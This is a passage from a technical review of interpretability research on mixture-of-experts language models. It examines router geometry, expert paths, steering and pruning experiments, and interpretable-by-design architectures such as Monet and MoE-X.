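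Only the part of a token's vector $x$ that lies in the directions spanned by the rows of the router's matrix $R$ affects the scores. Ye and colleagues separate it from the rest with a singular value decomposition, $R = U\Sigma V^\top$. If we keep only the columns of $V$ with non-zero singular values, they are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions as the router's rows. Projecting onto them splits the vector in two:

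$$x_{\text{read}} = VV^\top x, \qquad x_{\text{rest}} = x - x_{\text{read}}, \qquad R\,x_{\text{rest}} = 0$$

The paper calls the readable part "control" and the unreadable part "content". The experts still receive both.

For example, suppose a router has two experts with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a token has the vector (3, 1, 2). The token's scores are 4 and 2. Its readable part is (2, 2, 2), which gives the same scores, and its unreadable part is (1, −1, 0), which scores 0 for both experts.

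Even the readable part contains a direction that may not matter, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change which experts are chosen. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) remove this direction in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* by subtracting the router's average row from each of its rows. This changed neither the selected experts nor the prediction error in the four models they tested.

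Ye and colleagues applied their split to Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.5-Air, OLMoE, Granite-4-Tiny and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using about 2 million tokens of web text. The readable part is small because it can't have more dimensions than the layer has experts. It has at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions (1 percent) in gpt-oss-20b and at most 128 of 2,048 (6 percent) in Qwen3. The other four models fall in between.

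The researchers trained probes to find out which part contains more information about three surface features: the language, the token's identity and its position in the text. In all six models, it was the unreadable part. We would expect that from size alone, since 2,848 dimensions can hold more information than 32. A random subspace the same size as the readable part would have been a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't include one. It does show that the 2 percent of coordinates with the largest average activations predict the top expert with 31 to 78 percent accuracy, compared with 1 to 6 percent for a random 2 percent. Routers therefore rely heavily on a few large coordinates, but this doesn't show that they ignore surface features.

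However, size can't explain why the gap changes with depth. The readable part has about the same number of dimensions in every layer, but it contains the least information about surface features in the middle layers. Independent evidence also suggests that routing depends less on surface features there. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) found that copies of the same token had a routing similarity of 0.83 in the first layer. In the middle layers, this similarity fell, while routing became more alike for different tokens. Chen and colleagues also found that routing was most similar across languages in the middle layers.

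### Does the readable part rotate?

Ye and colleagues also trained probes to predict the highest-scoring expert at the current layer and at the next one. The approximate accuracies were:

| Part of the vector | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 99% | 35% |
| Unreadable | 67% | 65–75% |

They conclude that the readable part carries "almost no information" about which experts the next layer will use, and that experts transform the unreadable part into the next layer's control signal. On this account, the control signal rotates from layer to layer, so each layer sorts tokens by a different property, and a token's path through the experts reflects a specific combination of these properties.

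An accuracy of 35 percent is much lower than 99 percent, but it is far above chance, which is about 3 percent for 32 equally common experts. The bottom row also shows that a probe can predict a choice from information that didn't influence it. The unreadable part can't influence the choice of expert at its own layer, but it predicts that choice with 67 percent accuracy because it is correlated with the readable part.

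More importantly, routers with unrelated weights would produce much of this pattern without any hand-off by the experts. Suppose two consecutive routers each read 64 random directions in a 2,048-dimensional stream. On average, 64/2,048, or 3 percent, of what the second router reads lies in the first router's readable part. The rest lies in the first router's unreadable part, which should therefore predict the second router's choice better.

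The same problem affects the paper's measure of stability. Between neighbouring layers, the unreadable parts of a token's vector have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 to 0.90, and the readable parts are much less similar. But even if the vector didn't change between layers, two random routers would give a similarity of only about 0.03 for the readable parts and about 0.97 for the unreadable parts. A low similarity between readable parts may therefore mean only that the routers read different directions of a nearly constant vector.

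Labzin and colleagues corrected for this by rotating the readable parts from all layers into a common coordinate system. After alignment, a single linear rule explained 39 to 71 percent of the variation in the next layer's readable part, depending on the model. That is 79 to 90 percent of what a separate rule for each pair of layers could explain, so the readable part changes in a fairly regular way from layer to layer.

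They also compared the readable part with a subspace of equal size, made up of the directions in which the data vary most. In OLMoE, this subspace was easier to predict from layer to layer (79 percent of the variation, against 50 percent for the readable part), but it recovered only 67 percent of the selected experts, compared with 99.8 percent for the readable part. The test doesn't show whether the readable part sorts tokens by meaning any better than another subspace of equal size.

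### Tokens that share a path

The best-known example in "Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths" is the colon. Ye and colleagues plotted 500 paths of this token through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some colons introduced a type in Python code, some introduced a list or explanation, and some separated hours from minutes. The three uses formed visibly different bundles of paths. The researchers ordered the experts the same way in all three plots, so the difference doesn't come from the layout.

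*What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026), mainly a study of forcing tokens onto chosen paths, also compares the three uses of the colon in the same model. The most common top expert differed between the three uses in 26 of the 32 layers compared.

These results show that routing depends on context, but a simpler cue than the colon's function could explain them. A colon in a time follows a digit, a colon in a type annotation usually follows a variable name, and an introductory colon usually follows an ordinary word. These uses also tend to appear in different kinds of text. A stricter test would compare colons with the same function in different surroundings, such as times in program logs and in emails. It would also compare colons that follow the same word but have different functions.

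In the second example, by contrast, different tokens take the same path. Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b and recorded the top expert in nine middle layers, where the readable part contains the least information about surface features. One path contained "overseas" and two Chinese words that mean the same thing. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish for fat. A third contained the brands Adidas and McDonald and the Chinese name of Lenovo.

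Grouping by path can therefore bring translations and related words together. The paper calls these groups representative of thousands of others but doesn't report what share of the 10 million tokens belongs to such groups.

### Comparing equally fine clusters

Any sufficiently fine division of tokens will produce narrow groups. If routing were even, each of gpt-oss-20b's 32 experts would be the top choice for about 310,000 of the 10 million tokens, while the possible paths through nine layers outnumber the tokens by more than 3 million to one. Paths would therefore probably be more coherent than experts simply because they divide the tokens more finely.

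The router's geometry makes this even more likely. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick showed that tokens with similar vectors must get similar router scores. Suppose two tokens have the same top expert with probability $p$ in each layer, independently of the other layers. They then share a nine-layer path with probability $p^9$, which is 39 percent for $p = 0.9$ but only 0.2 percent for $p = 0.5$. Tokens that share a path therefore tend to be those whose vectors stay close together through all nine layers. Even untrained routers would pick out such tokens if the model's vectors were already organised by meaning.

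Ye and colleagues did include a comparison that addresses this problem. In each of the nine layers, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters by the readable part, then separately by the unreadable part and by the whole vector. They grouped tokens that were in the same cluster in all nine layers, sampled 100 groups for each kind of vector, and used an automated rating to exclude the few that had no clear interpretation. Then they counted the distinct tokens among 10 samples from each group:

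| Vectors used for clustering | Distinct tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Readable part | 4.3 |
| Unreadable part | 1.1 |
| Whole vector | 1.4 |

At least 95 percent of the groups passed the rating for each of the three kinds of vector. This test therefore found similar rates of interpretability, although the abstract says that clusters in the readable part are "substantially more monosemantic" than those in the full vector. A group that contains the same word used in the same way ten times has a single meaning, but the readable part's groups contain more varied words.

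This result is still interesting, because a group that combines translations is more useful to a researcher than ten copies of one word. But with 4.3 distinct tokens out of 10, more than half of a typical sample is repeats. Some of the remaining variety may be trivial too, since tokenisers usually treat "exhibition" and "Exhibition" as different tokens. The test also uses clusters in place of the model's actual paths, because the unreadable part and the whole vector have no expert paths of their own.

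The readable part's small size could explain some of the difference. A random projection from 2,880 dimensions to 32 typically changes the squared distance between two vectors by about a quarter, after rescaling. That would blur small differences between tokens, such as near-synonyms, and might put more distinct words in each group. Clustering tokens in random 32-dimensional subspaces would show how much of the rise from 1.4 to 4.3 comes from size. If those groups were just as varied and coherent, there would be no reason to attribute the result to the router.

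### One meaning per path, many paths per meaning

Even if every path had a single meaning, the partition claim would still require each family of concepts to have its own path. This is unlikely, given the results in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) recorded the top expert in every layer for 7.18 million tokens, using a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer. The tokens followed 6.26 million different paths, out of about $10^{29}$ possible ones.

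Gu and colleagues describe this as tokens clustering into a small fraction of the possible paths. But 7.18 million tokens can follow at most 7.18 million paths, so the fraction would be tiny even if every token took a different path. There were only about 0.92 million more tokens than paths used, so at most 0.92 million paths had more than one token. At least 5.35 million paths therefore had exactly one token, which accounts for about three quarters of the tokens. A researcher can't check whether such a path has one meaning, because it has no other token to compare.

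Some paths received many tokens, and the published examples have recognisable themes, including punctuation, people's names, time expressions and verbs such as "said" and "explained". These are mostly grammatical or functional categories, not subjects such as biology. The vast majority of paths have too few tokens to be described this way.

Athmaram and colleagues looked for paths by starting from concepts instead. At each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found the most common top expert for a concept's tokens. On average, 47 percent of religion tokens shared the same top expert, compared with 19 percent of generic tokens. When they compared six concepts, each had its own most common path in Qwen3 and OLMoE, but only five did in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and three in Qwen1.5-MoE.

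So a concept can have a typical route through the model even if few of its tokens follow the whole route. If 47 percent of religion tokens went to the most common expert in each of nine layers, and the layers were independent, only about 1 in 900 would follow the most common path through all nine. The real share is probably higher because a token's routing in one layer is related to its routing in others. Still, a researcher who studied only the typical path would miss most religion tokens.

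Shorter or less exact paths would collect more of a concept's tokens, but also more unrelated ones. A useful unit has to balance the two, so a study of paths should report both how many of a path's tokens belong to a concept and how many of the concept's tokens follow the path. The published groups give some idea of the first number but not the second.

A model may not need so many different paths. Gu and colleagues trained a model in which neighbouring layers share a router, and after about 1 percent of training they restricted it to its most frequent paths for the rest. With 500 paths, it averaged 48.9 percent on a set of standard tests, about the same as the 48.7 percent it scored without the restriction. It scored 48.2 percent with 100 paths and 46.2 percent with 10. Researchers could examine 500 paths one by one, although the experiment doesn't show that each has a single meaning.

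### How much information routing carries

Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, tested routing as a summary of whole texts. They took the router's probabilities for every expert in every layer at the last token and joined them into one vector. For OLMoE, this gives 16 × 64 = 1,024 numbers. They compared it with the usual choice, the model's final-layer vector, on six kinds of task, such as classifying texts and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The combined method adds up the similarities from both vectors. Without a special prompt, the scores were:

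| Model | Average, final-layer vector | Average, routing | Average, combined | Clustering, final-layer vector | Clustering, routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 35.4 | 35.9 | 43.3 | 25.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 35.2 | 29.5 | 42.3 | 24.3 | 10.6 |
| OLMoE | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.7 | 23.8 | 17.7 |

Routing was about as informative as the final-layer vector in two of the models, and combining routing with that vector helped in all three. Ye and colleagues suggest that routing helps because it strips away surface features. It may also help because the routing vector draws on every layer, while the final-layer vector may mostly reflect the word the model is about to produce. When Li and Zhou averaged the model's vectors over all layers, the result did worse on sentence similarity than the final layer alone. But averaging blends the layers, which the routing vector keeps separate.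 Routing can't contain any information that is absent from the full set of vectors the routers read.

The clustering results are more relevant to the partition claim, because these tasks require grouping texts by categories people have chosen. Routing did worse than the final-layer vector in all three models, and also when Li and Zhou asked the model to summarise each sentence in one word. Routing clearly carries information about meaning, but its strongest divisions don't seem to match human categories especially well.

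Li and Zhou's vectors also contain more than a path does, because they include exact probabilities, even for experts that don't run. Two texts can therefore have the same experts but different vectors. Still, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered about 91 percent of the tokens in short passages of web text from expert selections alone. Routing as a whole therefore preserves the identity of most tokens. This is consistent with the cross-language groups, which are based only on the top expert in nine middle layers, because how abstract a path looks depends on which layers and experts the researcher records.

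## Removing, forcing and steering experts

A routing pattern can reveal almost everything about a token even if the choice of expert hardly affects the output. For example, a model may not need the expert that receives all the chess text. Researchers therefore have to change which experts run to test the function claim, that each expert does one job and that removing it removes only that job.

### What an intervention has to show

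Suppose a model scores 80 percent on arithmetic and 70 percent on history, and deleting one expert lowers arithmetic to 50. The drop supports the function claim only if history stays near 70; if history falls too, the expert is important but not specialised. Arithmetic should also stay near 80 when a matched random expert is deleted instead, meaning one from the same layer that runs about as often and has outputs of similar size. Otherwise, the model may just be fragile in that layer. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), a study of models with purpose-built removable experts, measures the target ability, general ability and the effect of removing random experts. Studies of standard models often leave out at least one of these.

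A deletion that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because another expert may be able to do the same job. If either of two experts is enough for a task, the model loses the ability only when both are deleted. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, address this with Shapley values, which average the effect of removing an expert over many combinations of the other experts. In this example, removing one expert matters only when the other is already absent, so each gets half the credit.

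The result also depends on whether the router recalculates the gate weights after we delete an expert. In the four-expert example from the first section, the token (2, 1) goes to experts 1 and 2, with gate weights of 0.64 and 0.24 if the router calculates them over all four experts. If we delete expert 1, the router selects experts 2 and 4. They can keep their original weights, 0.24 and 0.09, or the router can recalculate the weights over the remaining three experts, which gives 0.67 and 0.24 and nearly triples expert 2's weight.

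Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) compared these choices in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, deleting the same experts each time. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were trained without this kind of rescaling, and applying it after the deletion lowered their average accuracy by a further 0.8 to 8.5 points. Some of the damage in a removal study can therefore come from the altered weights of the remaining experts.

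### Forcing a token onto a path

Athmaram and colleagues changed the routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B without deleting anything. To build a target path, they took a few example tokens and found the expert that most often ranked first for them in each layer. While the model wrote, they added a constant $b$ to the score of that layer's target expert $j^*$:

$$\tilde{s}_{j^*} = s_{j^*} + b$$

They usually set $b$ to 8 and steered layers 16 to 31. The target expert then joins the selected set, and the router still chooses the other seven. As a control, they gave the same bias to a path made of one random expert per layer.

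Their clearest result came from forcing colons that introduce a type in Python code onto the path of colons in clock times, this time steering layers 8 to 39. Instead of types such as "List[int]", the model wrote strings such as "188108824081". The share of digits in the output rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 for the random path.

The paper emphasises that this is 44 times the random path's share. Because the random path suppresses digits, the rise over the model's ordinary output is smaller, though still about ninefold. Most of the printed outputs aren't clock times, so the path seems to make the model write digits in general rather than clock times specifically.

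### Steering toward a concept

Athmaram and colleagues then tried to steer the model toward topics. They built a religion path from Chinese tokens and measured the probability of English religion words after 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the path couldn't succeed just by repeating the tokens used to build it. The religion path made the English religion words 7.1 times as likely as the random path did, and a second list of religion words 12.4 times as likely. Its effect was larger than that of any of 30 random paths.

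The generated text hardly changed. The same happened with a money path, which raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the random path's value but left their share of the text near 1 percent.

The researchers suggest that digits reach the text because writing one digit makes the model more likely to write another. Steering only the first of 12 generated tokens raised the share of digits from 0.085 to 0.21, and steering the first four raised it to 0.60. Four tokens are only a third of the output, so the model evidently kept writing digits after the steering stopped.

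They didn't run this test on concepts, and the size of the effect alone may explain the difference. The total probability of religion words rose from about 0.12 to 0.83 percent per token. If a model chose words at random according to the raised probabilities, only about 15 percent of its 20-token continuations would contain a religion word. If it always chose the most likely word, almost none would. By comparison, the clock-time path raised the probability of its own tokens to 46 percent.

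Religion and money were also the most successful of nine concepts. Steering worked weakly for law, with no effect on its second word list, and didn't work reliably for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time. Neither how rare a concept's words were nor how distinctive their vectors were predicted whether steering would work.

Some paths made words about a different concept more likely. The nature path multiplied the odds of religion words by about five but lowered the odds of nature words by a third. The law path raised the odds of religion words about as much as the odds of law words. So the experts that a concept's tokens use most often don't necessarily make the model more likely to write about that concept.

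### Expert identity and gate weight

Adding a bias of 8 to an expert's score selects that expert and also multiplies its weight relative to the others by $e^8$, or about 3,000. In Qwen3, the top-ranked expert has a gate weight of about 0.42 without steering, and the bias raises the target expert's weight to about 0.96. The other seven experts share the remaining 0.04, so a steered layer behaves almost as if it had a single active expert.

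This extra weight affects the output. Raising the bias from 6 to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457, even though the target expert already ranked first in every steered layer at a bias of 6.

To separate the effect of an expert's weight from the effect of which expert was chosen, Athmaram and colleagues gave one of the eight active places to either the religion expert or a random expert, and varied that expert's weight. The probability of religion words rose with the religion expert's weight, but the random expert never raised it above the unsteered level. At a nominal weight of 0.42, the religion expert multiplied the probability by 3.45 (95 percent confidence interval 1.44 to 9.82). At 0.125, an equal share for eight experts, it had no effect.

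The router then rescales those weights to add up to 1, which made them about 0.55 and 0.27. So the religion expert had an effect at a weight somewhat above what the router normally gives its top-ranked expert, but none at a weight somewhat below that. The rise at the higher weight was not statistically significant on the second word list.

The researchers also compared the religion experts with random experts matched for either frequency of use or output size. Under full steering, the religion path produced 3.7 times the religion probability of the frequency-matched experts and 6.6 times that of the size-matched ones. The choice of expert clearly matters, but the strongest evidence comes from layers where one expert has far more weight than usual.

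### Weaker results in other models

The religion path produced religion words at 3.2 times the random path's level in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times in OLMoE and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues say that steering works better when a model's paths are more distinct. These results don't fit that claim well, because concepts had more distinct paths in OLMoE than in Qwen1.5-MoE, yet steering worked better in Qwen1.5-MoE.

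OLMoE's gate weights don't normally add up to 1, so the bias raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98. With the total that high, the clock-time path didn't increase the share of digits. When the researchers kept the total at its usual level, the share rose from 0.043 to 0.281, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The religion path still didn't raise religion words above the unsteered level.

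Models with purpose-built routing can respond more strongly. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) raised the total probability of time-related words from 0.17 to 0.49.

Forcing an expert to run can show that the expert is able to push the output in some direction, but not that the model relies on it in normal use. Athmaram and colleagues therefore also removed one target expert from one layer of Qwen3 when the router had selected it without steering. They compared this with removing a matched expert, using up to 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts per concept. Removing the religion expert changed the probability of religion words by −0.09 percentage points relative to removing an expert with similar output size (confidence interval −0.43 to 0.24). The test found no reliable drop for religion or clock times. One layer's expert may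 matter little when the model has 47 other layers, so this result doesn't rule out a role for the whole path of experts through the model.

### Deleting half the experts

Studies of pruning, which deletes experts to save memory, make much larger changes. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, scored each expert by the average size of its weighted output over the set $X_i$ of tokens that it receives:

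$$S_i = \frac{1}{|X_i|} \sum_{x \in X_i} g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

They calculated the scores on data from a chosen domain and deleted the lowest-scoring half of the experts in every layer, without retraining. The data were programming exercises for the two smaller models in this table. The data for the two larger models also included examples of tool use and software repair.

| Model | Code, full model | Code, half deleted | Multiple choice, full model | Multiple choice, half deleted |
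|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.558 | 0.541 | 0.721 | 0.503 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.580 | 0.515 | 0.747 | 0.554 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.636 | 0.619 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.631 | 0.624 | 0.780 | 0.643 |

Lasby and colleagues also measured other abilities after pruning for code, and the losses were very uneven. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 97 percent of its code score but only 70 percent of its multiple-choice score. Kimi-K2's tool-use score fell from 0.666 to 0.564. They tested maths and creative writing too, but chose which experts to delete separately for each, so we can't tell from those scores how pruning for code affects either ability.

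The choice of experts matters a great deal. When Lasby and colleagues calculated the scores on general web text instead, code accuracy collapsed, and some of the compressed models produced no correct code. Ali and colleagues found that changing the domain of the data changed the set of deleted experts 4 to 9 times as much as drawing a new sample of general text.

So a model needs some experts much more for code than for general text. But multiple-choice scores were only slightly better when the researchers chose the experts using general text instead of code, so the two choices don't each protect a different ability. The main comparisons are also with other selection rules, not random deletion.

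The remaining experts aren't necessarily code specialists, either. With only half its experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B still answered about half the multiple-choice questions correctly. This kind of pruning can keep an expert because it contributes strongly to code, regardless of what else it does.

### Experts chosen for a domain or a fact

Hu and colleagues multiplied the router scores of their "domain" and "driver" experts by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8, instead of deleting the experts. Lowering the driver experts' scores reduced accuracy on school maths from 0.801 to 0.752 in Mixtral, from 0.846 to 0.758 in DeepSeek-MoE and from 0.812 to 0.750 in Qwen-MoE. The losses were 8 to 11 points on emotional dialogue but less than one point on MMLU. Raising the scores improved accuracy slightly in every case.

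The reported scores cover only the domain that each adjustment targets, so they can't show whether other abilities changed. They also aren't compared with the results of adjusting random experts. For maths, raising domain experts and raising driver experts give results that are identical to four decimal places in all three models, although the results of lowering them differ. The identical results may be a copying error.

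Multiplying a router score is also an awkward intervention, because its effect depends on the size of the scores, while routing normally depends only on the differences between them. Scores of 2 and 1 produce the same routing as scores of 12 and 11. But multiplying the higher score by 0.8 leaves that expert ahead in the first case (1.6 to 1) and behind in the second (9.6 to 11).

Dixit and colleagues calculated how much each of Mixtral's 256 experts contributed to arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities. In the first six layers, the same experts tended to matter for every task. In later layers, contributions were still similar for tasks within a domain, such as addition and multiplication, but much less similar between domains. This is better evidence of specialised function than a routing count, because it depends on what happens when experts are missing.

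They then removed experts and tested the model on maths word problems, where it normally scores about 65 percent. Removing the 40 experts that contributed most to arithmetic cut accuracy to zero, while removing the 70 that contributed least cut it by 14 percent. But one early expert had mattered a lot in all three domains. If it was among the 40, the collapse may reflect general damage. The researchers didn't test other abilities after these deletions.

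In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) looked for experts needed for individual facts. They asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B the same question in many languages, then found the experts with higher gate weights in languages where the model answered correctly than in languages where it answered incorrectly. To avoid generally useful experts, they excluded the first and last layers and any expert that was highly active on many questions. Switching off about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts made the model fail on over 40 percent of the questions.

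To test whether the effect is specific to a fact, the researchers also switched off experts identified for a different question. This is a demanding control because those experts passed the same selection process. When the researchers excluded fewer generally useful experts, failures became more common in both conditions, so the headline figure partly depends on how well the method filters out such experts. The study also used questions that the models already got wrong in some languages. Facts that a model recalls reliably may be stored more redundantly, and the researchers conclude that knowledge in MoE models is redundant and widely dispersed.

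### Experts that everything depends on

Removing certain experts from DeepSeek models can severely damage performance, although the evidence comes from relatives of DeepSeek-V3, not V3 itself. Dai and colleagues tested an early DeepSeekMoE model by blocking the experts with the highest router scores for each token and letting the router choose from the rest. The model's prediction error rose more than that of GShard×1.5, a more conventional MoE, which suggests that its experts are harder to replace. They measured only overall error on the Pile, not separate abilities. The blocked experts also changed from token to token, so the test doesn't show what any particular expert does.

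*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much larger effect in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. Removing a few "super experts" lowered its average score on five tests of science, maths and programming from 75.64 to 1.81. Removing the same number of random experts left the score at 75.53, or at 75.51 when they came from the same layers as the super experts.

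These experts pass the random-expert test but fail the selectivity test, because every measured ability collapsed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, the score fell from 71.5 to 5.05 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, so the drop doesn't show that it lost its knowledge of science. Ali and colleagues describe super experts as the source of massive activations, a few extremely large values in the residual stream, so removing these experts may disrupt processing that the model uses for every subject.

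Wang, Xu and colleagues found similar general damage in DeepSeek-V2-Lite when they suppressed the "standing committee", the experts that every subject uses, one layer at a time. Suppressing it in layer 1, 2, 3 or 9 cut MMLU accuracy from 39 percent to between 11 and 19 percent. Much of the loss came from missing answers, which rose from 3 percent to between 33 and 36 percent. The researchers rescaled the weights of the remaining experts, which Ali and colleagues found harmful in two models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite. If a committee had held 60 percent of the weight, rescaling would have multiplied the other weights by 2.5.

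### Taking part in a behaviour and having no other role

Fayyaz and colleagues (2026) have linked small groups of experts to whether a model refuses unsafe requests, and similar findings link experts to languages and code. Lasy and colleagues reply that an expert can take part in a behaviour without specialising in it. They argue that an expert that often runs on Spanish text will still have many other roles, and that in more varied text, Spanish will be only a small fraction of the text it processes.

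This distinction applies to all the positive results above. The religion experts can push Qwen3 toward religion words, but nobody has shown that they handle only religion. If removing 20 experts makes a model lose an answer, the model needed some of them for that answer, but it may also need them for thousands of others. Even if removing an expert harmed a model's Spanish and left ten other tested abilities unchanged, the expert might have another role that the tests didn't cover.

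The evidence from Lasy and colleagues covers when the router selects an expert, but not what the model loses without it. Researchers could remove the expert selected for both injuries and electronic components, measure how much prediction error rises on each kind of text, and compare the results with those from removing a matched expert in the same layer. If error rose only on text about injuries, the model might not need the expert for electronics, or another expert might be compensating. Removing experts in pairs or larger groups could help distinguish these two explanations.

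## Models trained so that their parts match concepts

Removing experts from a standard MoE model rarely takes away one ability and leaves the others intact. Standard training rewards accurate predictions and an even load across experts, and neither requires an expert to specialize in one subject. Several research groups have therefore changed the architecture or the training objective to make the partition claim true by design. They disagree about which part of the model should match a concept (an expert, a neuron or a single connection), and some of their designs have much larger drawbacks than others.

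### Experts built from interchangeable pieces

If a layer has too few experts for each micro-domain to have its own, the obvious remedy is to add more, but every new expert takes up memory. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, avoid most of this cost by building experts from interchangeable pieces. Each layer has 512 input pieces and 512 output pieces. Any input piece can combine with any output piece, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. The expert that combines input piece $i$ with output piece $j$ computes

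$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\phi(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

where $b_i$ and $c_j$ are constant vectors. In the version with 1.4 billion parameters, each expert has 16 neurons and about 65,000 weights. Storing 262,144 separate experts of that size would take 17 billion weights per layer, while the pieces take 34 million. Doubling the number of pieces on each side quadruples the number of experts, so the parameter count grows only with the square root of the number of experts.

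The router scores individual pieces rather than whole experts, and an expert's gate weight is the product of its two pieces' weights. If a token needs experts (1, 1) and (2, 2), the router has to select pieces 1 and 2 on both sides, so experts (1, 2) and (2, 1) also run. Monet reduces this problem by using several independent sets of scores in each layer (eight in the 1.4-billion-parameter version).

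The number of experts also overstates the number of separate parts. The 512 input pieces contain 8,192 neurons in total, which is four times the width of the residual stream, as in a typical dense layer. Each input piece belongs to 512 experts. If one of its neurons responds to both flour and fish, all 512 of them inherit the mixture. (In a second version, which performed better on benchmarks, the pieces are left and right halves of an expert, and experts share neurons in a similar way.)

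Some experts look very specific. One responds to names of US states and another to chemical formulas. The fragment "Bay" activates one expert in "Bay Area" and a different one in "Bayesian". However, in seven of the ten printed examples for the "Bay Areas" expert, the token that activates it is "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority", so the label is incomplete at best. Park and colleagues offer their automatic descriptions of experts only as examples and leave a quantitative test to future work.

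### Deleting a subject or a programming language

Park and colleagues tested the function claim by deleting groups of experts. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice as high as for any other. For each of 14 subjects, they deleted every expert assigned to it and measured accuracy on MMLU questions from all 14. On average, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points in the deleted subject and by 0.2 in the others. The drop was largest in chemistry, at 5.5 points, and was only 0.8 in law.

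The drops are selective, but the model's accuracy had little room to fall, since it scores about 35 percent on MMLU and guessing gives 25. In a dense model of similar size, suppressing the neurons associated with history lowered accuracy by 6.4 points in history and by 8.0 in biology. The effect on other subjects may be partly because the researchers suppressed a larger share of the dense model, about 6 percent of its neurons per subject compared with 2.2 percent of Monet's experts.

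A version of Monet trained on code gave clearer results. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of programming problems the model can solve within 100 attempts. The share of experts deleted comes from the published counts.

| Language deleted | Experts deleted | Change in that language | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| C++ | 4.1% | −15.2 | −1.8 |
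| Java | 5.2% | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | −9.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | 3.1% | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| PHP | 3.4% | −26.6 | −1.1 |

The number of experts deleted can't explain these drops, because performance fell least in JavaScript, which had the most experts removed. But deleting a language's experts may have reduced the model's tendency to write in that language more than its ability to program in it. Without its Python experts, the model answered one Python exercise with a shell script and another with a C-style main function.

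This supports the function claim better than most deletions in standard models do, but it concerns groups of tens of thousands of experts and doesn't show that any single expert has only one function. Park and colleagues' rule assigns only 32 percent of the experts in the general model to any of the 14 subjects, and the rest are generalists.

The researchers also deleted the experts whose routing correlated most strongly with toxic text. Before the deletion, 93 percent of a set of toxic prompts led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts. Deleting 4.1 percent of experts reduced this to 77 percent without changing the average benchmark score of 0.478. Deleting 14.4 percent reduced it to 56 percent and lowered the benchmark score to 0.467.

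The better version of Monet scored 0.6 to 1.7 points below dense models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, depending on model size and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Monet also saves no computation. Each token needs a different combination of pieces, so Monet computes all of them and multiplies the unselected ones by zero. The 1.4-billion-parameter version needs 8 percent more computation than its dense counterpart, even though groups of four layers share their routing decisions. Without that sharing, it needs 29 percent more.

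### Sparse activity inside each expert

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) try to make individual neurons interpretable, rather than whole experts. They treat an MoE layer as one very wide feed-forward layer with most neurons inactive. This width and sparsity should reduce superposition. But in a standard MoE, almost every neuron inside a selected expert is active. Their design, MoE-X, activates fewer neurons by using ReLU and a router that favors the experts in which the fewest neurons will fire.

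Counting the active neurons would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number. It treats the weights that connect input coordinate $m$ to an expert's neurons as draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$. The expected number of active neurons, out of $D$, is then

$$D\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_m \mu_m x_m}{\sqrt{\sum_m \sigma_m^2 x_m^2}}\right)$$

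where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a fraction of −1 gives 325 active neurons and a fraction of −2 gives 47, so the router prefers the second expert. This rule takes no account of subject and doesn't directly favour putting related concepts together.

Yang and colleagues trained models on chess games, because the position on the board provides correct labels for testing neurons. Their coverage score takes the best F1 score that any neuron achieves for each property of the board and averages these scores. Their reconstruction score measures how well the neurons recover the whole board. All the models in this table have the same number of active parameters:

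| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet (higher-scoring version) | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
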